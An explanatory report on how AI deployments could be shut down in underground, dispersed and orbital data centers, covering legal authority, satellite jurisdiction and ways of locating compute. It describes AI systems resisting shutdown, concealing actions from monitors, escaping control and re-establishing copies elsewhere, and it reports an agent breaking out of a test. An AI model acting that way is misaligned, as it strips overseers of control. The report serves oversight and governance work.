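# Shutting Down AI in Underground, Dispersed and Orbital Data Centers

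## What halting an AI deployment requires

Halting an AI system means stopping it on the computers that run it. Some data centers are underground, many AI systems run in several countries at once, and companies have begun to put AI chips into orbit. Governments and researchers who plan for a dangerous system mostly picture its computers in large buildings at known addresses, where an owner can give a command, a utility can cut the power, or officials can walk in. How well a shutdown would work underground, across several countries or in orbit depends partly on what the computers are doing and partly on what counts as stopping them.

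### Models, chips and data centers

An AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough suitable chips can run the model. Developers train a model by feeding it enormous amounts of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. Running the finished model is called inference. It happens when a chatbot answers a question, and also when an AI agent (a model connected to tools such as a web browser) works on a task for hours with nobody watching. A deployment is a model running inference for customers or for the company that built it.

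Training and inference both need AI chips, processors specialized for the arithmetic that models perform. The processing power they provide is usually called compute. Operators install the chips by the thousand in data centers, which supply electricity, cooling and fast connections between chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes sites as large as several football fields that cost up to several billion dollars, and cites an estimate that about 140 data centers above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Companies have since built much larger data centers.

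A large training run uses tens of thousands of chips together on one job. Inference is split among many separate copies of the model, each of which handles its own requests and needs relatively little compute. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), points out that the sites that could run a system are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than the sites that could have trained it. This makes a deployment harder to stop, because shutting down the large, conspicuous data centers may not be enough.

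### What counts as a halt

Halting a deployment means stopping one specific AI system from running. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses "Halt" more broadly, to mean a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying the most advanced systems. It uses "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let governments impose one. Stopping a single deployment is a smaller task, but it would use some of the same infrastructure.

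Four measures describe how well a halt worked. Time to halt runs from the decision to stop the system until the last targeted chip stops running it. Completeness is the share of running copies that stop. Duration is how long they stay stopped. Harm to bystanders includes harm to a hospital that loses its software and to people who live near a building under attack.

A US government order of June 2026 gives a real example of time to halt. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, the developer Anthropic received an export control directive barring foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disputed the government's reasons but complied, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). That evening Simon Willison (2026), who writes a blog on software, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once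 a minute. The last reply came just before 9:58 p.m., and the script received an error message a minute later. Time to halt was at least four and a half hours, with a cooperative operator. The full figure would also include the time between the government's decision and its sending of the directive, and any time that other copies kept running after Willison lost access.

Completeness is harder to judge. When one customer saw an error message, copies could still have been running on Anthropic's own machines, or on those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud services also offered Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the controls ended on June 30 and general access returned on July 1, nineteen days after the order. Some US organizations got Mythos 5 back sooner, after a government approval on June 26. The directive concerned only foreign nationals, but the shutdown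 also harmed bystanders, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and so cut off everyone. It described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were one underlying model with different safeguards, so an order against Fable 5 alone would have left the same model running as Mythos 5. Whoever drafts an order must therefore decide whether it targets a product, a set of weights, or also the versions that others have derived from those weights. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, defined a full shutdown broadly. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the definition covered the training run, the model and every derivative under the developer's control.

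### Six means, in order of force

The mildest way to halt a deployment is a command from the operator, the company or agency that controls the computers. The operator can refuse requests to the model, unload the weights from the chips or switch off the machines. Companies routinely use the lighter forms of this power. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on running models, lists Anthropic's documented ability to throttle, suspend or terminate a customer's access. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the same abilities over the systems themselves, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026).

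Cutting the power stops the chips regardless of what their software is doing. However, a cut at the building's grid connection also cuts power to every other customer inside, and on-site batteries and generators may keep the chips running. The model's weights survive on storage drives. Cutting the network cables prevents the model from reaching its users or the outside systems on which it acts, but the chips continue computing. This contains the model but does not count as a halt under the strict definition of time to halt.

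Entry and seizure puts officials in physical control of the machines. It takes longer than a phone call but, unlike a power cut, also gives them the stored weights and logs. A stop function in the hardware would disable chips on a remote signal, or when a permission expires, without the owner's help. It involves no violence, but it ranks high in the order because it overrides the owner from a distance and could, through error or abuse, disable many sites at once. It is also the least mature of the six means. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gave hardware-enabled mechanisms its lowest readiness grade, reserved for technology without even working prototypes, and gave data-center-level controls its highest. Destruction, whether by sabotage, bombing or an anti-satellite weapon, is the last means and the only irreversible one.

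Colgan and colleagues order the responses differently, by precision and cost. Their sequence starts with monitoring, followed by revoking the system's credentials, shutdown of the model by its developer, shutdown of the facility by its operator, compelled disconnection from the network, and finally disconnection from the electrical grid, which they consider the bluntest and most expensive step. Nearly every step belongs to a different actor, which is itself a practical difficulty. *The Law of Stop* illustrates this with an AI agent, which consists of a model and a program built around it. The model's provider can stop the model from answering, but the program keeps running, and instructions it has already issued may still take effect. The customer or a cloud company can shut down the program's server, but someone can restart the program elsewhere. A utility can cut the power, but this may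 corrupt the logs and does nothing about effects already outside the building. Stopping the agent effectively may require several of these parties to act at once.

### Stopping a site and stopping a model

All six means act on particular machines or on access to them, but a model can run on other machines. If officials shut down a data center while another copy of the weights exists elsewhere, whoever holds that copy can restart the model on other chips. Confirming that a site is off therefore doesn't establish that the model has stopped. Officials would also need an inventory of the model's copies, and there may be no such inventory.

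Copies of a model can get out of reach in several ways. A developer may publish the weights, or a thief may take them, and *The Closing Window* (2026) judges it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could then run on a cluster that nobody monitors. If only a small group had received the weights, authorities might still prevent further spread, but verifying that no one had made another copy would be extremely difficult. An ordinary license can also put a copy out of reach. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines in a shared data center. The license restricts what the firm may build but gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware, so the developer cannot switch it off. Colgan and colleagues also concede that cutting the power is unlikely to stop a system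 that can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

Some AI deployments would be much harder to halt than others. Barnett and colleagues say that shutting down AI systems that remain inside data centers is relatively straightforward technically, but they are unsure whether any method would work on a system that has spread across personal computers. The methods they suggest researching for that case, such as shutting down parts of the electrical grid or disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, would do very badly on the fourth measure.

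*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it contributes to. Even a complete halt does not undo what people and other systems have already done based on a model's outputs.

### Why hardware came to look like the lever

If weights are so easy to copy, it makes sense to look for something that is not. The idea of governing AI through its hardware goes back at least to work by Tim Hwang in 2018, and Sastry and colleagues developed it in detail in 2024. Their starting point was a contrast. Anyone can duplicate data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, and after publication it is hard to control who uses them. A chip is a physical object with a finite output, and while one person uses its capacity nobody else can. They attributed four properties to compute:

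- It is detectable, because large-scale training and deployment need thousands of chips in big buildings that consume a great deal of power.
- It is excludable. Whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, in the crudest case by disconnecting it from the network or the power supply.
- It is quantifiable, since one can count chips and measure their speed and memory.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. In 2024 one company, TSMC, made most of the world's advanced AI chips, with lithography machines that only ASML produced, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data center graphics chips.

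Sastry and colleagues rated compute high on all four properties, but they rated a trained model low on detectability and quantifiability and medium on excludability. These ratings reflect the difference between a site and a model.

They made this argument mainly about developing AI, however, and were more guarded about deployment, which is what a halt concerns. They noted that relatively few data centers hosted a significant part of the compute for the most advanced models, which gave regulators some leverage, but also that a single copy runs on so little compute that finding the computers running it would be extremely difficult. That leverage has probably weakened since. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies better algorithms as the most widely discussed threat to it, because developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability.

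Underground, dispersed and orbital data centers each affect different properties that a shutdown depends on. Building underground mostly makes a data center harder to detect. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that some data centers might be hidden underground or inside other industrial facilities, though they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way. Once the site is known, the rock makes it harder to enter or bomb, but the operator's shutdown command works as well underground as it does on the surface.

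Dispersal also weakens detectability, since each part can be small, and quantifiability, since someone has to add up chips across many owners and countries. Training used to require one huge cluster, but Rahman (2026) argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that recent methods could let developers train advanced models on scattered hardware, and that a regulator who found one of the machines might be unable to prove that it belonged to the operation.

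Data centers in orbit are easy to find, because observers on the ground can track satellites and count launches, but their excludability is weaker. If whoever holds the chips in a data center on the ground refuses to shut them down, a government can enter the building and cut the power. It cannot do that to a satellite, so it might keep full legal authority over the company and still have no practical way to act without the company's cooperation.

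Underground, dispersed and orbital data centers all depend on chips from the same few firms. Controlling that supply can limit the machines an operator adds later, but it doesn't stop those already running.

### The easy case

Suppose a model runs in a single building that draws 100 megawatts from the public grid, and the operator is willing to help. If each chip uses one to two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the building holds 50,000 to 100,000 chips. The building is easy to find because it appears in satellite images and in the records of the planning authority and the utility.

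An authorized official calls the operator, whose scheduling software lists the machines that hold the model. Staff block new requests, end the jobs in progress and unload the weights, while machines serving other customers keep running. They then revoke the credentials needed to reload the model and lock away the stored copies (deleting them would also destroy evidence). Officials can roughly check the shutdown from outside by reading the electricity meter, since idle chips draw much less power than busy ones. If the control software fails or an intruder has tampered with it, staff can switch off the equipment by hand. If the power has to be cut, someone must shut off the backup supply as well as the grid connection, because on-site power kept data centers running through two recent grid disconnections that Colgan and colleagues examined.

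Such a halt would do well on all four measures. It could be complete, it would last as long as the operator kept the weights locked away, and it would barely affect anyone else. Its speed is the least certain. The software steps could take minutes, but the June 2026 order took more than four and a half hours to reach one user of a cooperative company, and a planner without a rehearsed procedure should expect the halt to take hours.

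Most of this depends on the operator's willingness. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the operator of the same building refused, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could cut the power both quickly and lawfully, and that the realistic way to force a shutdown would be through the courts.

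## Who may order a shutdown, on the ground and in orbit

To halt an AI deployment lawfully, an official needs the legal power to do so and someone to give the order to. As of December 2026, the United States has no federal law for this purpose. Its officials have relied on export controls, and a bill that would create such a power is pending in a House committee. The European Union already has such a power, but it covers only the EU market. For satellites, a 1967 treaty determines which country has jurisdiction, while licensing rules deal mainly with radio signals, orbits and debris.

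### Export controls as a substitute

The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how broadly the government can apply an existing law. Anthropic said the Commerce Department acted after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, as Roll Call reported in *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). With the safeguards bypassed, the model could find security flaws in software and demonstrate how to exploit them.

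Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality. A company that did could have obeyed the same order by cutting off only foreign nationals, and its chips would have kept running. Export controls therefore let the government deny a model to certain people, and the general shutdown in June was a side effect. Lieu's office called the use of an export law awkward and cited the episode as a reason for new legislation.

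### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken out of an internal test and into another company's systems.

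A company has to comply only if it and its AI system both meet a threshold. The system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. The company must run the system, offer it to third parties through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates' revenue. The Secretary would update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and then annually, taking into account national security, the burden on small businesses and how developers release their model weights.

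A covered company would have to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also consider requiring a graduated set of responses that starts with slowing the system or disabling one of its capabilities. Another response in the set would move whatever depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version. This would reduce harm to bystanders, since a hospital could switch to an older model when officials halt the current one.

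Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill recognizes four kinds, all of them outside structured testing:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
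- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system escapes control, meaning that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

The Secretary could order a shutdown only after an incident had happened, although evidence of a credible risk could trigger the company's own graduated measures. If officials learned that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but nobody had yet tried, the bill would not let them shut it down. The bypass that Amazon's researchers found would probably not have qualified either, because a weakness in a model's safeguards is not on the list. Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the June episode, but officials in the same position might still have to turn to export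 law.

Concealment is likely to be the hardest incident to establish. Officials would need to show that a model had an intention and hid it, and researchers do not agree on how to do that. The other three incidents leave more ordinary evidence, such as server logs or an estimate of the damage.

An order would go to the company, which would have to preserve the weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The bill requires these steps "as soon as practicable" but sets no limit in hours, so it would not guarantee how quickly a shutdown happens. After the company confirmed, the agency would verify compliance through audit, telemetry (data the machines automatically send about their own operation), on-site inspection or other forensic review.

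The company could petition the Secretary for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not decide within five days, the petition would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill contains no rule on whether that court may suspend the order while it considers the case, but appeals courts ordinarily can.

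The Secretary could impose penalties of up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations, but would have to offer a hearing first. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, $20 million is about fifteen times its daily revenue from the system. For one earning $50 billion a year, it is about 15 percent of daily revenue. Such a company could afford to defy an order for several weeks, although the Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce it.

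### Where the bill would reach

The bill has no clause on the location of the hardware. The company has the duty to stop the system, and that duty would apply equally to machines in a Virginia suburb, a disused mine or a satellite. The Secretary could also investigate outside the United States, "consistent with applicable law", which presumably means with the consent of the country concerned.

Checking compliance would be harder in orbit. Inspectors cannot visit a satellite, so they would have to rely on audits and telemetry, which depend largely on records from the operator's own systems. Those records may be enough when the operator is cooperating, but they are weak evidence if the operator is lying or has lost control of its systems.

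The definition of a covered company leaves larger gaps. The bill doesn't cover a firm that runs a powerful model only for its own purposes, because the firm doesn't offer the model to anyone else. It also doesn't cover a company in its first year of sales, because the company had no revenue the year before. A developer that gives its weights away may never earn enough from them to be covered. A licensee that adapts someone else's model and runs it on rented machines, like the firm that Colgan and colleagues imagined, would need $500 million in revenue of its own before the Secretary could order it to do anything. The bill also exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use.

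Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to a gap for unreleased models, because the bill covers only systems offered to third parties. The bill's text is less clear about developers that also sell other models. It defines a covered system by computing cost alone and puts the requirement to offer the system to others in the definition of a covered company, so a large developer's unreleased model might count. The exception for structured testing is a second difficulty, because an escape could begin during a test. Officials could reply that the exception no longer applied once the system had left the test, since the bill defines red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws) as taking place in a controlled environment.

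### Status and objections

At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when all pending bills lapse. If that fails, he will be better placed to try again, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on November 18 and his party will control both chambers from January. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority.

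In September senators blocked the AI Emergency Button Act, a bill by the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy that would have required developers to build systems that people could shut down in an emergency. The idea has support in both parties.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, thinks a shutdown mechanism is the wrong priority. He told NBC News that AI systems cannot yet seize computers by themselves and resist being turned off, and that lawmakers should require monitoring instead. His objection applies to only part of the bill, because a company might also need to quickly stop a malfunctioning model that doesn't resist, and the bill's threshold for deaths and economic damage covers that case. Monitoring is also useful only if someone can act on what it finds. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a separate bipartisan proposal, would set federal standards for both tracking AI agents in real time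 and revoking their access.

Congress is also divided over how far federal rules should override state laws. Lieu accepts that federal rules could override weaker state rules but opposes barring states from setting stricter ones. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill on oversight of advanced AI, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since published a summary under which more protective state laws would survive. The outcome could determine whether a state may adopt its own shutdown requirement, as California's legislature tried to do in 2024.

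### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can already order a company to take a model off the market. The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives the Commission sole power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Under the Act's timetable, these rules took effect in August 2025 and the enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

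Articles 91 and 92 allow the Commission to demand documents and to evaluate a model itself, through the customer interface or the source code. Under Article 93 it can then request that the provider comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores such a request faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum is $1.5 billion, equal to the highest American penalty accrued over 75 days.

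The Commission can act earlier than the Secretary could under the American bill. Under Article 93, it can require measures against a risk when its own evaluation gives rise to serious and substantiated concern, without waiting for deaths or a loss of control. However, it would probably act more slowly, because the Act has no emergency track for these models and the Commission may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider.

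Like the American bill, the AI Act applies regardless of where the chips are. It covers any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company has its offices. A provider from outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative inside it, whom the Commission can address. But withdrawing a model only stops its supply in the EU, and the provider may keep running it for customers everywhere else. The Act also excludes models used solely for military or national security purposes, along with research and testing before a model's release, so the Commission has little power over a model that a company uses only internally.

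### Which country controls a satellite

Two articles of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which every major spacefaring country has joined, matter for a shutdown. Article VI makes each country internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which need "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate country. Under Article VIII, the country that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it while it is in space, and going into orbit does not change who owns it.

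A satellite on the American registry is under American jurisdiction wherever it is. It can pass over France several times a day without coming under French law, because countries have no sovereignty over outer space. When several countries launch a satellite together, a later convention requires them to agree on which one registers it, so there should be only one registry to consult.

If American law contains no power to order a shutdown, though, the treaty does not supply one. Each country decides in its own law how to supervise its companies, and Article VI does not require it to be able to stop a satellite's computers. The treaty also does not define which country is the "appropriate" one, so a company could look for a country with light supervision, much as shipowners choose where to register their ships.

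### The duty to stop transmitting

International law requires one kind of off switch on satellites. Article 22 of the Radio Regulations, a treaty administered by the International Telecommunication Union, requires operators to fit them with devices that can stop their radio emissions immediately by remote command. The American counterpart comes from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses commercial radio use. Section 25.207 of its rules requires satellites to have a reliable way to stop transmitting, such as ground commands, timers or limited battery life.

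These rules exist to prevent radio interference, because a satellite whose transmitter nobody can turn off may disrupt other users of the same frequencies for years. The processor is separate from the transmitter and can keep computing after transmission stops, for as long as the solar panels supply power.

The rule would have even less effect on SpaceX's planned data center satellites, because they will rarely use radio. They will connect mainly by laser, and the Radio Regulations apply only to frequencies below 3,000 gigahertz, far lower than those of laser light. In a letter to the FCC, SpaceX (2026) described its radio links as "cold backup" and said that normally no satellites would transmit by radio. An operator could therefore comply fully with an order to cease radio emissions while its satellite ran a model at full capacity and sent out the answers by laser.

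SpaceX plans to pass the traffic by laser to its Starlink internet satellites, which will send it on to ground stations, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Starlink's radio transmitters do come under the rule, but silencing them would also cut off Starlink's internet customers.

The FCC is rewriting the part of its regulations that contains section 25.207. The commissioners voted 3–0 for the overhaul on July 22, 2026, according to Akin's *Space Law, Regulation and Policy Update* (2026). The American rule may therefore get a new number or new wording, but the international requirement still binds the United States.

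### Conditions in the SpaceX license

On November 25, 2026, the FCC licensed SpaceX to launch up to a million data center satellites, the first approval of its kind in the United States. The license allows radio only for backup and emergency communications, including tracking and commands, and does not protect those links from interference by other users, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026). The license's first deployment deadline requires one working satellite by November 2033.

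The conditions on disposal are the most detailed. The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for satellites below 600 kilometers and deferred the company's request to leave dead satellites in high orbits or in orbit around the sun (Canales, 2026, *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit*). Canales previously worked for Viasat, one of the companies that opposed the license. SpaceX's proposed layout has room for about 200,000 satellites below 600 kilometers, so at least 800,000 of the full million would fly higher, where the FCC has not yet accepted a debris plan.

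SpaceX promised controlled reentry for the lower satellites, with fuel reserved for it. Its figures imply that the descent takes about three months. A satellite that had lost propulsion would take 1.2 to 1.9 years to fall. The disposal rules therefore ensure that each satellite stops eventually, but too slowly to be of much use in an emergency.

None of the conditions in these accounts requires SpaceX to be able to stop the computing or to report which models the satellites run. That fits the FCC's narrow view of its role. According to Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, the agency treated effects on the environment and astronomy as outside its jurisdiction. It is therefore unlikely to claim authority over AI models. Its new satellite rules do add a reporting duty, but the FCC describes this as covering data on where objects are in space.

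### Whether orbit is a legal vacuum

Some commentators believe that computers in orbit are entirely outside the law. Vishal Sharma, who campaigns on AI governance, argues in *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (JURIST) that AI systems on satellites, which he calls "Legal Ghost Ships", cannot easily be inspected, sanctioned or shut down, and that companies are building a territory where governments' kill switches do not work.

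The treaty does not support the claim in that form. Unlike a ship without a flag, a registered satellite has one country with jurisdiction over it and a duty to supervise its operator. The operator also has offices, employees and bank accounts on the ground, where a court can reach them. Sharma himself notes that the United States would keep jurisdiction and control over SpaceX's hardware. He attributes this to Article VI and the launching country, but the relevant provision is Article VIII, which gives jurisdiction to the country of registry.

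Governments have also used their power over satellite companies. *Space race or space divide*, an opinion article in The Space Review, describes how commercial operators, under pressure from the US government, stopped selling images of the region during the conflict between Iran and the United States. American licenses for many imaging satellites also let the Commerce Department order temporary limits on what the satellites photograph, a power known as shutter control. Congress could create the same kind of power for computing in orbit, but so far it has not.

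Sharma is more convincing about inspection and foreign governments. Nobody can board a satellite to audit it, and the country of registry has no treaty obligation to enforce another country's privacy law. A user's government may have good reason to want a system stopped but no authority over the machine. This difficulty will grow as more countries take part. Smith cites a list of nine companies planning orbital data centers. Five are American, so the other four would answer mainly to other governments.

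### An American model on American satellites, serving France

Suppose an American company runs a model on US-registered satellites and sells access to users in France. The traffic travels by laser to a communications satellite, by radio to a ground station, and then over the internet. Both governments decide that the model is dangerous.

The United States has jurisdiction over the company and the satellites. Under existing export law, it could order the company to cut off foreign nationals, as it did in June 2026. The French users would lose access, but the satellites would keep serving Americans. If the AI Kill Switch Act became law and the company met its thresholds, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to stop inference entirely after a covered incident.

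The FCC could try to modify the company's license, but it normally has to give a license holder at least thirty days to object. In a national emergency, the president can close radio stations under the Communications Act. That would shut down the ground stations and the radio transmitters but leave the processors running. Any of these measures that would stop the processors depends on the company sending a command.

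France has no jurisdiction over the satellites, so it could not lawfully order them out of orbit or have its own engineers send them commands. It also could not use the AI Act's powers over general-purpose models, which belong to the Commission. The Commission could request that the company withdraw the model across the EU and fine the company if it refused.

French authorities could act faster through other laws. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. France's counterpart has the same powers under the EU's data protection law. The order worked even though OpenAI's computers were outside Italy, and such an order would also work on computers in orbit if the company chose to obey.

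If the company refused, France could still act against the connections on its territory. Courts can order internet providers to block a service. The telecoms regulator controls the frequencies that ground stations and customers' dishes use in France. In April 2022, the country's highest administrative court annulled Starlink's frequency license because the regulator had not consulted the public first, and the regulator issued a new one in June. Closing French ground stations alone might achieve little, because the company could bring the traffic down in a neighboring country and send it on by cable.

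France would be in a much stronger position if a French company controlled the satellites. Under its Space Operations Act of 2008, officials can at any time give instructions to the operators they authorize to protect people, property, public health or the environment. That wording might well cover an order to switch off the computers. If the satellites are American, France and the Commission can cut off European users' access to the model, but it will keep running for everyone else unless the company agrees to stop it or Washington orders the company to do so.

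## Finding the computers and learning what they run

Officials will struggle to enforce a shutdown order against an unwilling operator unless they know where its computers are. To judge whether the shutdown is complete, they also need to know how many chips each site holds and which model those chips are running. Outsiders can usually find a large data center and estimate its size fairly well, but they can rarely tell which model it runs without help from the operator or its staff.

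### Where the site is

A large data center takes many months to build, and satellite images show the work from the first cleared land to the finished roofs. The research group Epoch AI compiles a public database of AI data centers. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The analysts usually begin with a lead, such as a news report or a building permit. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana.

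Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The database concentrates on large sites, mostly in the United States, so many of the missing sites are probably small or outside the country rather than hidden. Some large buildings are hard to recognize, such as Amazon's standard design, which can house tens of thousands of chips without any obvious cooling fans outside.

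Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out what would be visible at sites of different sizes. It measures size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's computing performance.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What is visible outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building |
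| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

They conclude that satellites reliably reveal sites above 10 megawatts and may fail below that. The evidence for this threshold is thin, since it comes from one image classifier, which recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below. Even if the threshold is accurate, it is far too high for some treaty proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes monitoring any cluster of more than 16 H100s.

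Electricity use is a second kind of evidence. Aluminum smelters use about as much power as a large data center, and public satellite images show the transmission lines that serve them. *An International Agreement* considers it unlikely that any large data center currently runs on buried lines. Utility records can also help, because a data center draws nearly constant power day and night, while most commercial buildings do not. However, cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and chemical plants also have steady loads, and the utility has to share its records. An operator could also generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much.

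Almost all of this electricity ends up as heat, which infrared cameras can detect. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes infrared imaging as particularly promising for finding concealed sites because the heat is difficult to mask. It also says that operators could evade detection by building underground or by pumping the heat into a large body of water.

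Investigators can also start from the chips and follow sales, customs and financial records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in its data to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough and very high upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Sales records also show who bought the chips but not where they are installed. Chips that report their own location might provide that information.

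Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone can confidently rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider the larger one difficult to conceal. Hiding a site has its own risks for the operator. An underwater data center, for example, would be invisible to satellites, but few companies know how to build one, and any of their employees could reveal it (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025).

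### How many chips it holds

Epoch AI estimates the number of chips mainly from the cooling equipment. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit in a high-resolution image, count the units and measure their fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products then estimates how much heat the equipment can remove. Analysts divide this figure by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies to get the power available to the computers, then divide by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, to get the number of chips.

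At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI's analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what the water flow in a permit implied. In theory, the true capacity of a cooling unit could be twice or half the model's estimate. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare, its estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure, though it had used the same data to adjust the model. It expects its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time.

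Permits help catch mistakes in power estimates because they often list the backup generators and their capacity. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Epoch AI made a larger error at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where its analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

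The last step, estimating the number of chips from a site's power, adds more uncertainty because different chips use different amounts of power. If Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site contains, it assumes they are the types the owner was acquiring about three months before the site opened. Someone planning a halt also needs to know how many chips are switched on. Cooling equipment shows only how much computing a building could support, so a half-empty building may look the same as a full one. Only an inventory, checked during a visit, would give officials a count precise enough to confirm that every chip had stopped.

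### Which model the chips are running

Satellite images do not show what software a computer is running. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that the site has 237 megawatts of computing power and the equivalent of 199,000 H100s, but labels its identification of Google DeepMind as the user "speculative". Contracts between AI developers and the cloud companies that rent them chips often also keep the customer's identity secret.

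Several research groups have tried to infer what a chip is computing from the electricity it uses. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded the current while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work, and trained a classifier to distinguish training, inference and non-AI computing. The classifier was right 97 percent of the time on models it had not seen. Training was distinguishable because it includes a step that updates the model's weights and briefly changes the current.

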